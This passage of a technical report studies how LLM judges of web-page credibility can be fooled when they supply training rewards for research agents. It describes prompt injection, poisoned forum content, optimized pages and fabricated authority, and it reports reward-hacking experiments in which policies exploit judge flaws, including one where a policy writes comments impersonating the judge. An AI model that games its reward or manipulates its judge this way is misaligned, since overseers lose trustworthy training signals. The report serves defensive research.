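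The policy can make references a weaker cue even if no page changes. When it learns to look for pages with references, the share of reliable pages among its citations might rise from 50% to 75%. But once nearly every cited page has references, their presence can't help the judge separate reliable pages from unreliable ones. If the judge also gives more credit for longer reference lists, training will push the policy towards pages with the longest lists, which may well belong to sellers.

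Cues that are hard to fake stay useful longer. Anyone can copy the layout of a journal article, but it's harder to fake a doctor's listing in a public register of licensed physicians. A reference to a real trial is useful if the trial found what the page claims. The judge gets its evidence by checking the register or the trial, and the mention on the page only identifies what to check.

### Stripping the formatting

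The simplest remedy is to give the judge plain text without headings, lists, tables or bold type. This probably removes only a small part of the problem. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, judges still chose the right answer to a mathematics problem 91% to 98% of the time when the wrong answer was professionally formatted. Fabricated authority was much more effective, and converting to plain text doesn't remove it because it consists of words.

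Selvam and Ghosh also found a limited effect. The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, but the test could not show whether the agent was more likely to cite the page at all. The version that changed only the layout gave unstable results.

Ordinary text extraction often leaves formatting in place. In the same study, 93% of the extracted page texts still contained heading marks. These are easy to remove, but a table of doses may become hard to read without its rows and columns, so a developer should check that the judge still interprets the claims correctly after the formatting is removed.

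Hiding the page from the judge would remove every style cue, and Yao and colleagues found that page text sometimes made models worse at ranking sites. But a judge that sees only the site's name can't detect a false claim on a good site.

### Warning the judge

Another easy remedy is to tell the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues compared a warning in the instructions with self-debiasing, in which the judge decides, checks its decision for bias, and decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer in the authority test.

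| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

Self-debiasing fixed only 28 of Opus's 106 mistakes, while the warning fixed 62. Self-debiasing did worse because the judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false in its self-critique, but still called its decision unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question. For formatting, self-debiasing helped all three judges, while the warning made each of them very slightly worse.

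The gains from the warning may be misleading, because the false answer always had the citations and the true answer never did. A judge that rejected anything with a citation would score 100%, but on real web pages it would mark down health agencies and university hospitals. A fair test needs pairs in which the reliable page has references as well.

Pradhan and Goley tested both valid and invalid evidence. They scored how closely a model's estimate followed a given source, from 0 (it followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed that source). A checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for lowered Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Because trust in valid evidence often fell too, they conclude that prompts produce blanket scepticism.

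That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a training reward, where the gap between the ratings of good and bad evidence matters more than their overall level. With the checklist, the gap widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus. But someone has to know the errors in advance to list them. A general instruction to think critically did little, and a policy may find pages with errors that nobody listed.

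### Checking references

Checking whether references exist catches the fabricated ones used by Ye and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues. Code can cheaply look up a title or an identifier in a publication database, and a missing record is a good reason to look closer. But the check doesn't catch real references that don't support the claim. For example, the magnesium seller could cite ten real sleep studies that found no cure for insomnia.

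This is why the specimen rubric has the judge read one of the page's references. Choosing it at random is better than taking the first, since a seller could put the only good reference at the top.

The result of the check should also change the rating automatically, because judges that notice a problem often fail to act on it, as the self-critiques about fabricated citations show. The models in Pradhan and Goley's study also did this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called a margin of error suspiciously narrow but still gave the source significant weight. Code could set the score for references to 0 when the cited study doesn't support the claim, so that the score doesn't depend on the judge acting on its own finding.

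### Rating the claims separately

A more thorough remedy is to keep the page's presentation away from the model that checks its claims:

1. One model reads the page and lists its factual claims in plain sentences, without the author's credentials, the tone or the layout.
2. A second model sees only the list and looks for independent evidence on each claim.
3. A third rates the publisher from a stored dossier.
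4. Code combines the results by a fixed rule.

In step 1, the model should split a sentence such as "Harvard researchers have shown that magnesium cures insomnia" into a claim about magnesium and a claim about what the researchers found. The second model can then check both, and the name "Harvard" doesn't lend support to the claim about magnesium.

Some evidence suggests that models judge a claim better when they see it alone. All six models in Pradhan and Goley's study spotted the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed it by itself. When it appeared among several sources, the five models whose reasoning the team could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. But reviewing a claim alone didn't help with every error. At most 23% of reviews caught another impossible statistic, a p-value too small for the test that supposedly produced it. The models also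 criticised every valid claim they saw, so a judge that only looks for faults would mark down good pages too.

Outside evidence makes the separation useful. Zhu and colleagues kept only false documents that five models with search tools had all labelled misleading, yet the agents in their study often believed these documents. Given this selection, the result doesn't show that such checks are always right, but it does show that a focused check can reject documents that persuade an agent in the middle of a long task.

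The restyled pairs can also test this arrangement. If the first model works as intended, both versions of a page produce the same list of claims and get the same accuracy score. Where the scores differ by more than the noise, comparing the two lists will show which cue the first model failed to remove.

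## Testing whether text on a page can manipulate the judge

A reference list can raise a page's rating even if the author only wanted to impress human readers. But some authors write text to influence the models. They can do this in three ways, which differ in who benefits and which defences work.

| Case | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized page | The magnesium seller rewrites the blog so that AI search tools quote it more often. | The seller. Honest publishers do the same, and some improve their pages. |
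| Planted content | Someone posts false praise of the seller's product on a forum page that agents often read. | The seller, who borrows the forum's standing. |
| Injected instruction | The page contains text addressed to AI models, which people may not be able to see. | Whoever controls the page. The text doesn't have to persuade anyone. |

Most of the evidence concerns agents that answer questions from web pages. The closest experiment on judges used ratings of relevance, not credibility.

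### A test on judges of relevance

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, had GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. They then added a random sentence on an unrelated subject to relevant passages. GPT-4o still gave a 3 to 53% of the altered passages when the sentence came first, and to 31% when it came last. When the passage was a 200-word text that GPT-4o had written itself, it gave a 3 every time. Passages with a hateful sentence added still got a 3 in 41% of cases, compared with 63% for ordinary sentences of similar length.

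Adding the query's words to a page about something else, a trick from the early days of web search, almost never worked on GPT-4o. But when Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had rated 2, its rating rose to 3 for 46% of them.

They then used a defensive prompt to instruct GPT-4o to give a 0 for harmful, irrelevant content and never to give a 3 to a passage with unrelated material. The table shows the results for random sentences on two standard sets of queries.

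| Measure | First set: ordinary prompt | First set: defensive prompt | Second set: ordinary prompt | Second set: defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages rated 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
| Altered passages rated 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Mean error against human ratings | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

About one in ten altered passages still got a perfect score. The judge's error against human ratings grew by 13% on one set and 22% on the other.

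The 90% in the middle row overstates how well the attack worked. The scale defines a 2 as a passage that has some answer, possibly hidden among extraneous information, and many of the altered passages fit that definition. The share of perfect scores is therefore the better measure.

A credibility judge uses different criteria, so these rates don't carry over directly. But it can probably also base its score on the good part of a page and ignore the rest. An accurate article on sleep with one false sentence about magnesium could then score too high.

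### Generative engine optimization

In *GEO* (November 2023), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" for rewriting web pages so that AI search tools make more use of them. They tested nine kinds of rewriting, such as adding statistics or quotations, on a benchmark of 10,000 queries. For each query, GPT-3.5 wrote answers from the top five Google results, one of which the team had rewritten. They reported that rewriting could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%.

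Marketers often cite that figure as a promise of high rankings in ChatGPT. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, traces it to a narrower result. When the team added quotations to a page, its share of the answer, weighted toward earlier passages, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. The page was already one of the five the model received, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting makes a page easier to find.

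By July 2026, when Martinez reviewed 45 studies, the evidence for optimization had weakened. In one benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant gain, and gains shrank as competitors adopted the same methods. In another benchmark, which included the search and ranking stages, rewriting the body text reduced final citations by about 6%. Martinez found good evidence that rewriting changes how a model uses a page it has already received, but no technique that reliably made pages easier to find across platforms and over time.

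This limit doesn't protect a credibility judge, because the judge only rates pages that the policy has already found and cited.

Optimization is also hard to detect. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that a rewritten page can keep all its original facts, so fact checks and filters for injected instructions find nothing wrong. The rewrite adds features such as statistics and references, which are also common on good pages. Their defence trains a ranking model to place the original page above the rewritten one, and gives the answering model written advice drawn from earlier successes and failures. It reduced average attack success from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the system kept 94% of its use of benign evidence.

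A credibility judge needs a slightly different goal, which is to give a rewritten page the same rating as the original, not a lower one, if both make the same claims. Otherwise it would lower the ratings of reliable sources, such as hospitals, when their pages are well edited.

### How often agents meet bad pages

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common content farms, sites that publish large numbers of shallow articles to attract search traffic, are in search results. GPT-4.1 wrote queries for 1,000 invented users, and the team collected 8,933 top results from Google. GPT-4.1 then flagged 380 of them (4.3%) as probable content farms. People didn't check these labels, so the true share could be higher or lower. GPT-4.1 might well miss a content farm with a clean layout and plausible references.

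To measure the harm, the team added one unreliable page, written by a model, to real search results in 300 test cases. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs when it received the results of a single search. In a deep research set-up, which can search again and compare sources, the rate fell to 57.4%. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches. These rates overstate the danger of an average bad page, because the team kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

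Further searching helped much more against injected instructions than against misinformation. For GPT-4.1-mini, going from a single search to deep research reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 88.9% to 9.4%, but that of misinformation only from 96.7% to 77.2%.

An attacker can plant text on a page that someone else owns. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. These made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open research agents retrieved, and the same few often came up for many questions on a topic. The researchers simulated adding a short passage to one such page, promoting something that doesn't exist, without changing the live web.

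The agents received the edited page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 34% to 61% of all reports cited it. In the detailed results, 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product or service, rising to 38% to 51% when the agent had received the page. The abstract gives 38% to 51% as the citation rate instead. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so agents on newer models may do better.

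The results depended heavily on the subject. Once the edited page reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in only 0% to 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice. A later test used a more varied set of 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, and 10% of reports named a nonexistent compound. By then, moderators of one such forum had acknowledged real attempts of this kind.

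### False evidence works better than instructions

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of manipulation. They gave 13 models 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced some of the search results, and checked whether the answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

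| Manipulated content | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A misleading search summary over a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A page from an invented institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An invented institution and pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

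Hidden commands now mostly fail against these models, but false evidence still misleads many of them. The two most successful methods also replaced three search results instead of one, which explains part of their lead. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, using pages that seemed independent, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institution's page made almost no difference.

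This is a problem for a credibility judge because checking whether independent sources agree is one of the best ways to catch a false page. If the seller controls three of the sources being compared, their agreement makes the false page look more credible.

### What changes inside a reward

In all these experiments, the attacker wants to influence an AI system's answers. When the judge supplies a training reward, text on a page can manipulate it without an attacker, though this is an inference from how GRPO works, not an experimental finding. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies from a search covering January 2023 to September 2026, and none of them targets a judge that supplies a training reward.

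Suppose a supplement shop that doesn't know about the training run writes a page to appeal to AI shopping assistants, and the text happens to raise the credibility judge's rating from 0.3 to 0.7. One of eight rollouts finds the page, cites it and gets the highest reward in its group. Training then reinforces whatever led the policy to the page, perhaps a habit of putting brand names in its searches.

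A policy can find such pages by chance because it reads so many pages overall. If each rollout in a run as long as DR Tulu's read ten pages and 4.3% of those came from content farms, the policy would read content-farm pages more than 400,000 times. How fast it learns to prefer them depends on how often it cites them and how often the judge wrongly accepts them.

Training also removes an obstacle that a real attacker faces. Chen and colleagues assumed that the manipulated pages would appear in the search results, though this is often difficult. A policy writes its own queries, so it can learn the ones that bring up pages the judge overrates.

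The reward could instead teach the policy to resist manipulation, if the judge detects things that the policy misses. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a filter, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, even though the same model was usually misled by them when acting as an agent. A reward based on that filter would teach the policy to avoid the pages the filter catches. But the filter missed 56%, and the team had not tried to disguise the pages. As the policy stops citing the pages that lose reward, it could cite the missed ones instead.

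### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to separate the page's text from the judge's instructions. The developer marks where the page begins and ends, tells the judge to treat everything between the marks as material to assess, and chooses a model trained not to obey instructions found there. In their review, Luo and colleagues note that attackers who know about these defences have repeatedly broken them. The defences also do nothing against planted claims or optimized pages, which contain no instructions.

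Removing text that people can't see helps a little more, because it also removes hidden false evidence. But the software has to render each page as a browser would, which is slower than extracting the text, and may lose useful image descriptions written for blind readers.

Looking for strange wording is a poor defence. Zhang and colleagues tested standard measures of how predictable a text is and found that the planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter for awkward text would discard real users' comments first. Warnings in the prompt also have a limited effect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a defensive prompt lowered attack success from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

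As with style cues, one model can list a page's claims and another can rate them, which is a better defence against optimized pages. This should also remove most injected instructions, unless the first model obeys them or copies them into the list. It doesn't stop planted false claims, because the first model will list them with the others. The extra step takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every retrieved page with a language model would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls their agents make. The first model may also leave out a caveat, which can make a careful page look wrong.

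When the judge rates a page from a stored dossier and an outside search, the page's claims about its own credibility don't affect the rating. This works well against a seller's blog, but less well against content planted on a reputable site, which benefits from that site's reputation. A dossier can correctly describe a forum as well moderated but contain no information about a comment posted yesterday. The judge should therefore rate user posts separately from the site that hosts them.

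Excluding user-written pages is simpler. When Zhang and colleagues did this with one agent, its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although it used about two fewer pages per question. They warn that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. But a person asking how to cancel a broadband contract may need first-hand accounts that official pages leave out.

The outside search can also turn up false agreement. Before counting three pages as three independent sources, the judge should check whether they share an owner or all rely on the same original. This check takes more searches, and for a new site there may be nothing to find.

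A second judge from another model family helps if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20% of manipulated pages, and the reward uses the lower of their two ratings. Only 4% of the pages get past both judges if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if their mistakes are the same. The real figure is probably in between, since many of the passages that fooled GPT-4o in Tamber and Lin's study also fooled two search-ranking models with very different designs.

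Still, a judge from a different model family is better than a second copy of the policy. Martinez recommends separating the model that writes answers from the one that judges them, and Chen and colleagues found evidence for this on consumer technology questions. When an attack had succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers at 0.30. When the attack had failed, the ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. A judge from the policy's own family might therefore overrate answers most when manipulation has worked.

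A second judge roughly doubles the cost of rating and rejects more good pages. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of reliable pages, taking the lower of the two ratings could reject up to 20% of them. Suspicious models can make this worse. None of the attacks in the main experiment worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in a small follow-up with no attack, it wrongly rejected a real AI agent program or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

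The last defence is against websites that recognize an AI agent's requests and send it a different page from the one people see. Spammers have long done this to search engines, but Luo and colleagues found no study in their main collection that examines it for research agents. A developer can check for it by fetching the page again through an ordinary browser on another network and comparing the two versions. Many differences will be innocent, such as advertisements, cookie notices or prices that depend on the visitor's country, so comparing the claims makes more sense than comparing the exact text. Checking every page would double the number of downloads, but a developer could check only pages with high ratings, since those are the ones the policy will learn to cite.

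The labels used to test the judge can also be wrong if a site shows human raters a different version of a page than it showed the agent. If a rater opens the link and sees a clean page, the rater will mark it reliable, and the judge's correct low rating of the version the agent received will count as an error. Raters should see a saved copy of that version.

### Testing a judge with its defences

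The test can use the same design as the restyled pairs, with a clean and a manipulated version of each page. Researchers already have collections of such pages, and a developer can run the test offline without publishing any of them. The main result is the rise in the false acceptance rate from the clean versions to the manipulated ones, reported separately for optimized pages, planted content and injected instructions. An average over all three could look good simply because most current models ignore hidden instructions.

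The test also needs unaltered reliable pages, including some with commercial text and some with user comments. Tamber and Lin noticed the drawback of their defensive prompt only because they also measured agreement with human ratings. Finally, someone who knows how the defences work should try to get past them, because a policy in training will have about a million chances to do so by accident.

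## Predicting which unreliable pages a policy will learn to cite

The tests described so far can find kinds of page that a credibility judge overrates. A policy won't learn to cite all of them, because it can only earn reward for citing pages it comes across. The experiments below offer evidence about which flaws in its reward a policy learns to exploit. In these experiments, policies were trained on mathematics, programming or written answers, and none of the rewards included page ratings.

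### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, break a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the extra score that the judge gives for certain features, such as self-praise. The noise is the variation in score when the judge rates the same text again. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

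Training can do this because GRPO receives only the sum. Suppose a health agency's page has a true quality of 0.85 and no bias, while the redesigned magnesium blog has a true quality of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6. The blog gets 0.9, so the rollout that cites it gets the higher reward. Bias favours the same features every time, so the policy can learn to cite pages that have them. Noise can also raise the blog's rating above the agency's, but it is just as likely to lower the blog's next rating, so it gives the policy no consistent pattern to learn.

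Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards mostly support this distinction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy on programming tasks and flipped verdicts at random, at the same rate for right and wrong answers. The policy's best average test score was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts flipped and 0.869 with 30% flipped. At 50%, where the verdicts contain no information, it was 0.781. Raising the error rate from 5% to 30% therefore removed only about a fifth of the gain over training on uninformative verdicts, though most of these results come from single runs.

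Errors with a pattern can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the policy began to write code with made-up output instead of working out the sum. Two things helped predict the outcome: how often the policy already used the word, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

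Wang and colleagues found something similar when they added a known bias to a judge. In each of eight runs, they gave a 4-billion-parameter policy a bonus for one feature: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them. On health questions, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and hacking began at step 460. Each of the two kinds of task had only three such runs, but hacking of the different features began in the same order in both.

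If this carries over to pages, the most dangerous unreliable pages are those cited in otherwise good reports. A trade group's page about its own industry is often on topic and full of figures, so a report that cites it may also score well on the rubric. Training could then reinforce citing such pages even without the extra reward from the credibility judge's mistake.

### What a judge with 90% accuracy can miss

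Suppose a judge gives every reliable page a score of 0.8. One unreliable page in ten is polished enough to get 0.9, and the rest get 0.3. If a developer tests the judge on pairs of one reliable and one unreliable page, it scores the reliable page higher in 90% of them.

A policy in training tries many pages rather than random pairs, and training favours the pages with the highest ratings. If its searches for a question find ten unreliable pages, the chance that at least one of them outranks every reliable page is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With thirty unreliable pages, the chance is 96%. Finding additional reliable pages doesn't lower this chance, because reliable pages are all rated 0.8.

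This result doesn't follow from the accuracy figure alone. A second judge might rate every unreliable page 0.3, nine in ten reliable pages 0.8, and the tenth 0.2. It would also order 90% of pairs correctly, but it could rank an unreliable page first only if it gave 0.2 to every reliable page the policy found. The result therefore depends on which pages get the highest ratings.

The 65% also rests on assumptions that would often fail in real searches. One is that the ten pages are independent. If they belong to two owners, each of whom polishes all of their pages or none, the chance falls to 19%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found strong clustering in the errors of rule-based checkers of mathematics answers. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers to the same problem, the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts worth about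 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may only reflect differences in how hard the problems were. Clustering concentrates overrated pages on fewer questions without reducing their total number, and a long training run will reach those questions anyway.

The example also assumes that no reliable page is rated above 0.8. If one in ten were rated 0.95, a set of ten reliable pages would include at least one of them 65% of the time, and that page would be rated higher than the polished page. A high credibility rating also doesn't guarantee a high reward, since a rollout that cites the polished page may do worse on the rubric.

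*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether errors in ordering pairs predict what training will do. The policy explained why a computer's access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and the team could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. One faulty reward checked that the policy had cited enough reasons to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It ordered 21% of pairs wrongly and was too generous on average. After training, the policy scored 0.94 on this reward, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation cited eight reasons when only three mattered.

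A language model judge did much better. It ordered 9% of pairs wrongly, about as many as the judge in the example, but was slightly too strict on average. The policy trained on its scores ended at 0.865, against 0.871 with the exact reward. This was a single run, but it shows that a 10% error rate can be harmless when the errors don't favour something the policy can easily do more of. Across the team's original runs, generous rewards did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misordering. A second set of runs confirmed that generous rewards did more damage, but didn't confirm the size of the difference.

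### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it produces the flawed pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured both rates before training and multiplied them:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered mathematics problems. A judge compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The team studied 14 patterns that fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured how often each judge accepted each pattern by giving it an example for 471 problems, and how often the starting policy produced each pattern by sampling 4,000 of its responses.

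On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few for training to pick up. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with answers that showed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version of the policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for a third. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples.

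The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 runs that used a policy with the planted patterns, and in none of the three that used a policy without them. The team also ran four tests in which a rule blocked one pattern, and six in which they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The table shows how often each measure picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first.

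| Highest value before training | Main runs with exploitation | One pattern blocked | Two patterns planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| False acceptance rate | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern to increase sharply was neither the judge's worst flaw nor the policy's most common behavior. The last two columns are a less fair test of the single measures, because the team chose cases in which exposure disagreed with one of them. Exposure also predicted timing, as doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

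The false acceptance rate is still useful. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated the patterns that the policy exploited from the others with a score of 0.937, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing. One judge with 98% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another judge with 93% accuracy accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the policy exploited it in one run.

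#### Hard questions

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this, because it gives an accepted response a larger advantage when most of its group fails. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, so a successful trick received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems.

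A question with few good sources may be a research agent's equivalent of a hard problem. If seven of eight rollouts cite pages that the judge rates poorly, and the eighth cites a polished sales page that the judge rates highly, the eighth gets a large advantage.

#### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not which one it keeps using. In one run with two planted patterns, the policy started 2.5% of its responses with "{", and the judge accepted 69% of those. It wrote "Thought process:" in 0.7% of responses, and the judge accepted 86% of those. With 256 responses per step, that gives about 4.3 undeserved rewards per step for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, but by the end "Thought process:" had replaced "{".

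At first, most responses in the group are ordinary failed attempts, so any trick that the judge accepts scores above the group's average. Once the policy uses "{" in nearly every response, that average approaches 69%, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still score above it on average. In all six runs where a new pattern later replaced the old one, the new pattern had the higher false acceptance rate.

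Lyu and colleagues' results are persuasive, but only for a narrow setting with one small policy, one kind of problem and 14 patterns that researchers already knew about. The 12 successful predictions in the main runs also come from only three starting policies. Because the team planted the patterns, the experiment doesn't show how such habits arise naturally.

### Applying exposure to pages

Extending this method to cited pages is straightforward, although it is untested:

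1. Run the starting policy on a few hundred training questions and collect the pages it cites.
2. Have people identify the unreliable pages and group them by type.
3. Calculate each type's share of all citations.
4. Measure how often the judge accepts each type, using the false acceptance test described earlier.
5. Multiply the two rates.

There would be less need to plant anything, because research agents already have many bad habits that training could amplify. Seo and colleagues' judge rated 27% of the citations from ten existing models unsuitable. The table uses invented figures for three types of page.

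| Type of unreliable page | Share of citations | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of company press releases | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Polished pages from trade groups | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Pages with instructions to the judge | 0.05% | 95% | 0.05% |

The policy would get about 40 times as many undeserved rewards from press releases as from the instructions, even though the instructions are by far the judge's worst flaw. A developer who looked only at acceptance rates would fix that flaw first.

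This ranking needs a correction for the judge's average acceptance rate, and the correction probably matters more for pages than for mathematics. If a credibility judge accepts most citations, a type of page that it accepts only 25% of the time will usually leave a rollout below its group's average. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a corrected score, which starts from the pattern's acceptance rate minus the judge's average, multiplied by the pattern's frequency. This score also picked out the first pattern in all 12 main runs and in all six runs with two planted patterns.

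The next table applies that calculation to the same three types. A negative number means that training would discourage citing those pages.

| Judge's average acceptance rate | Press releases | Trade groups | Instructions to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20% | 1.00% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 0.40% | 0.80% | 0.04% |
| 50% | −2.00% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| 70% | −3.60% | −0.20% | 0.01% |

Press releases rank first only if the judge rejects nearly all citations. Trade groups rank first over a wide middle range of acceptance rates. If the judge accepts 70% of citations, exploiting its worst flaw is the only exploit that would still increase the policy's reward, and the policy would learn it slowly because it so rarely encounters the pages involved. A developer therefore also needs to know the judge's average acceptance rate, preferably measured separately for questions with few good sources.

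The calculation assumes each rollout has one citation and a yes-or-no rating. In a report with twenty citations, one bad page changes the average rating only a little, and other differences between rollouts can easily hide that change.

Another difference is that a policy can write "{" as often as it likes but can cite only pages that its searches find. Press releases are common, while pages with instructions to the judge may be too rare to take over even if the judge always accepts them. Rare types are also hard to measure, because a type with a 0.05% share would appear only about five times in 10,000 citations, and an even rarer type might not appear at all. They still matter, because a takeover favours whatever the judge accepts most. If the policy settles on trade-group pages, the group's average rises towards 60%, and a page that the judge accepts 95% of the time becomes more attractive.

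### Does a stronger judge help?

A stronger judge seems to reduce reward hacking a good deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. On the medical rubrics, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of the policy's newly gained credit that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

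It is less clear whether the judge also has to match the policy's ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the policy learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge. The hacking happened faster when they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to very short answers. They argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge lowers its quality and also widens the gap between it and the policy, so this test can't show which of the two matters.

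Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by pairing two small policies with eight judges, in 12 combinations. The task was school-level mathematics, and the judge did not see the correct answer. If the gap between judge and policy set the pace, policies should have taken at least as long to fool judges with a bigger lead over them. In two comparisons Wang had chosen in advance, they fooled those judges sooner. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over a 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter one, yet the smaller policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner.

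The judge's own skill predicted the depth of hacking better than the gap did. Wang measured skill before training as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that the judge ordered correctly. This share had a correlation of −0.69 with the final depth of hacking. But 12 combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues.

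Even the most skilled judge in Wang's study accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later in training. It initially ordered 88.5% of pairs correctly, close to the 90% in the selection example. A much weaker judge came to accept 100% of the policy's answers, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. These solutions are more like a polished but false web page than a lone "{" is.

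Size is an unreliable sign of a judge's strength. Within each model family, Wang's policies fooled the larger judge less, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in 2026 accepted "{" as a correct answer on 85% of problems. xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter model built specifically to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never managed to exploit it.

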